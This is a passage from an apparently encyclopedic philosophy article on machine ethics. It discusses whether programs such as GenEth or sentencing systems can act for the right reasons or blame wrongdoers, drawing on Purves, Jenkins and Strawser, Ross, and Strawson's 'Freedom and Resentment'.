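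This doesn't follow, because many particular programs are certain to stop. GenEth's learned principle compares a short list of numbers with fixed minimums, and an ordinary neural network classifies a case in a fixed number of operations. A programmer can also set a time limit, after which the machine does something safe by default. And if a moral agent had to be certain of always reaching a decision, people would not be moral agents either, since Vera, for example, might never make up her mind.

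### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that autonomous weapons would be objectionable even if they always made the right choice. In a 2015 article, they imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the reasons that justify killing in war. They think there is something wrong with sending him to kill people. They argue that a weapon that selects its own targets has the same defect because it cannot act for the right reasons.

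Ross's theory suggests a reply. He held that an act can be right whatever the agent's motive, but that it is morally good only if the motive is good. The sociopath can therefore do what is right without doing anything morally good. A program that advises Vera not to lie to the court can also be correct without having a motive, as a calculator can be correct about her taxes. If she takes the advice because she cares about fair trials, her motive is good.

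This reply works for a program that advises people but less well for one that punishes them. Punishment is supposed to condemn the wrongdoer, and it seems to matter whether the person who sends Karl to prison does so because he deserves it or because she enjoys it. A program that passed sentence would do so for neither reason. It could not take revenge on Karl, which is an advantage, but it probably could not condemn him either. The objection therefore applies when people let the machine carry out its own decision, but not when the machine only predicts verdicts about Vera, derives them from a theory or works out what she should do.

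### Blame without resentment

Whether a program could condemn Karl depends partly on what blame is. In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", the philosopher P. F. Strawson tied blame to feelings such as resentment and indignation, which people have because they expect goodwill from one another. He contrasted these feelings with an "objective attitude", which regards a person as a problem to manage or treat. If Strawson is right, a program that calculates that a beating deserves six years in prison is not blaming Karl, because it has no such feelings towards him.

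However, a judge can sentence Karl without resenting him, and most people would prefer that she did. A programmer could also start with a default rule that people deserve blame for the injuries they cause, then add the exceptions Strawson described. Strawson observed that we resent an injury less, or not at all, if it was an accident or if the person did not know what he was doing. We also tend to suspend resentment towards young children and people with severe mental illness.

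But the judge knows what resentment is and has some sense of when it is out of place. The program is like a colour-blind man who sorts paint with a light meter. He may sort it perfectly, but people who can see colours had to tell him which readings count as red. If Karl turned out to have taken a medicine that nobody knew could cause violent rages, the program would have no exception for this until people had worked out whether they still resented him.

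The objection applies to a program that is supposed to decide by itself what Karl deserves, but not to one that predicts when people will blame him or derives his sentence from a stated scale. How strong it is depends on how desert is related to resentment. Some retributivists believe that Karl would deserve to suffer even if nobody resented what he did. For them, resentment is at most a way of detecting desert, and a program might detect desert just as well. Others think that what a person deserves depends on what it is fitting to resent, and they will doubt that a program could find out what Karl deserves without relying on people who can resent him.
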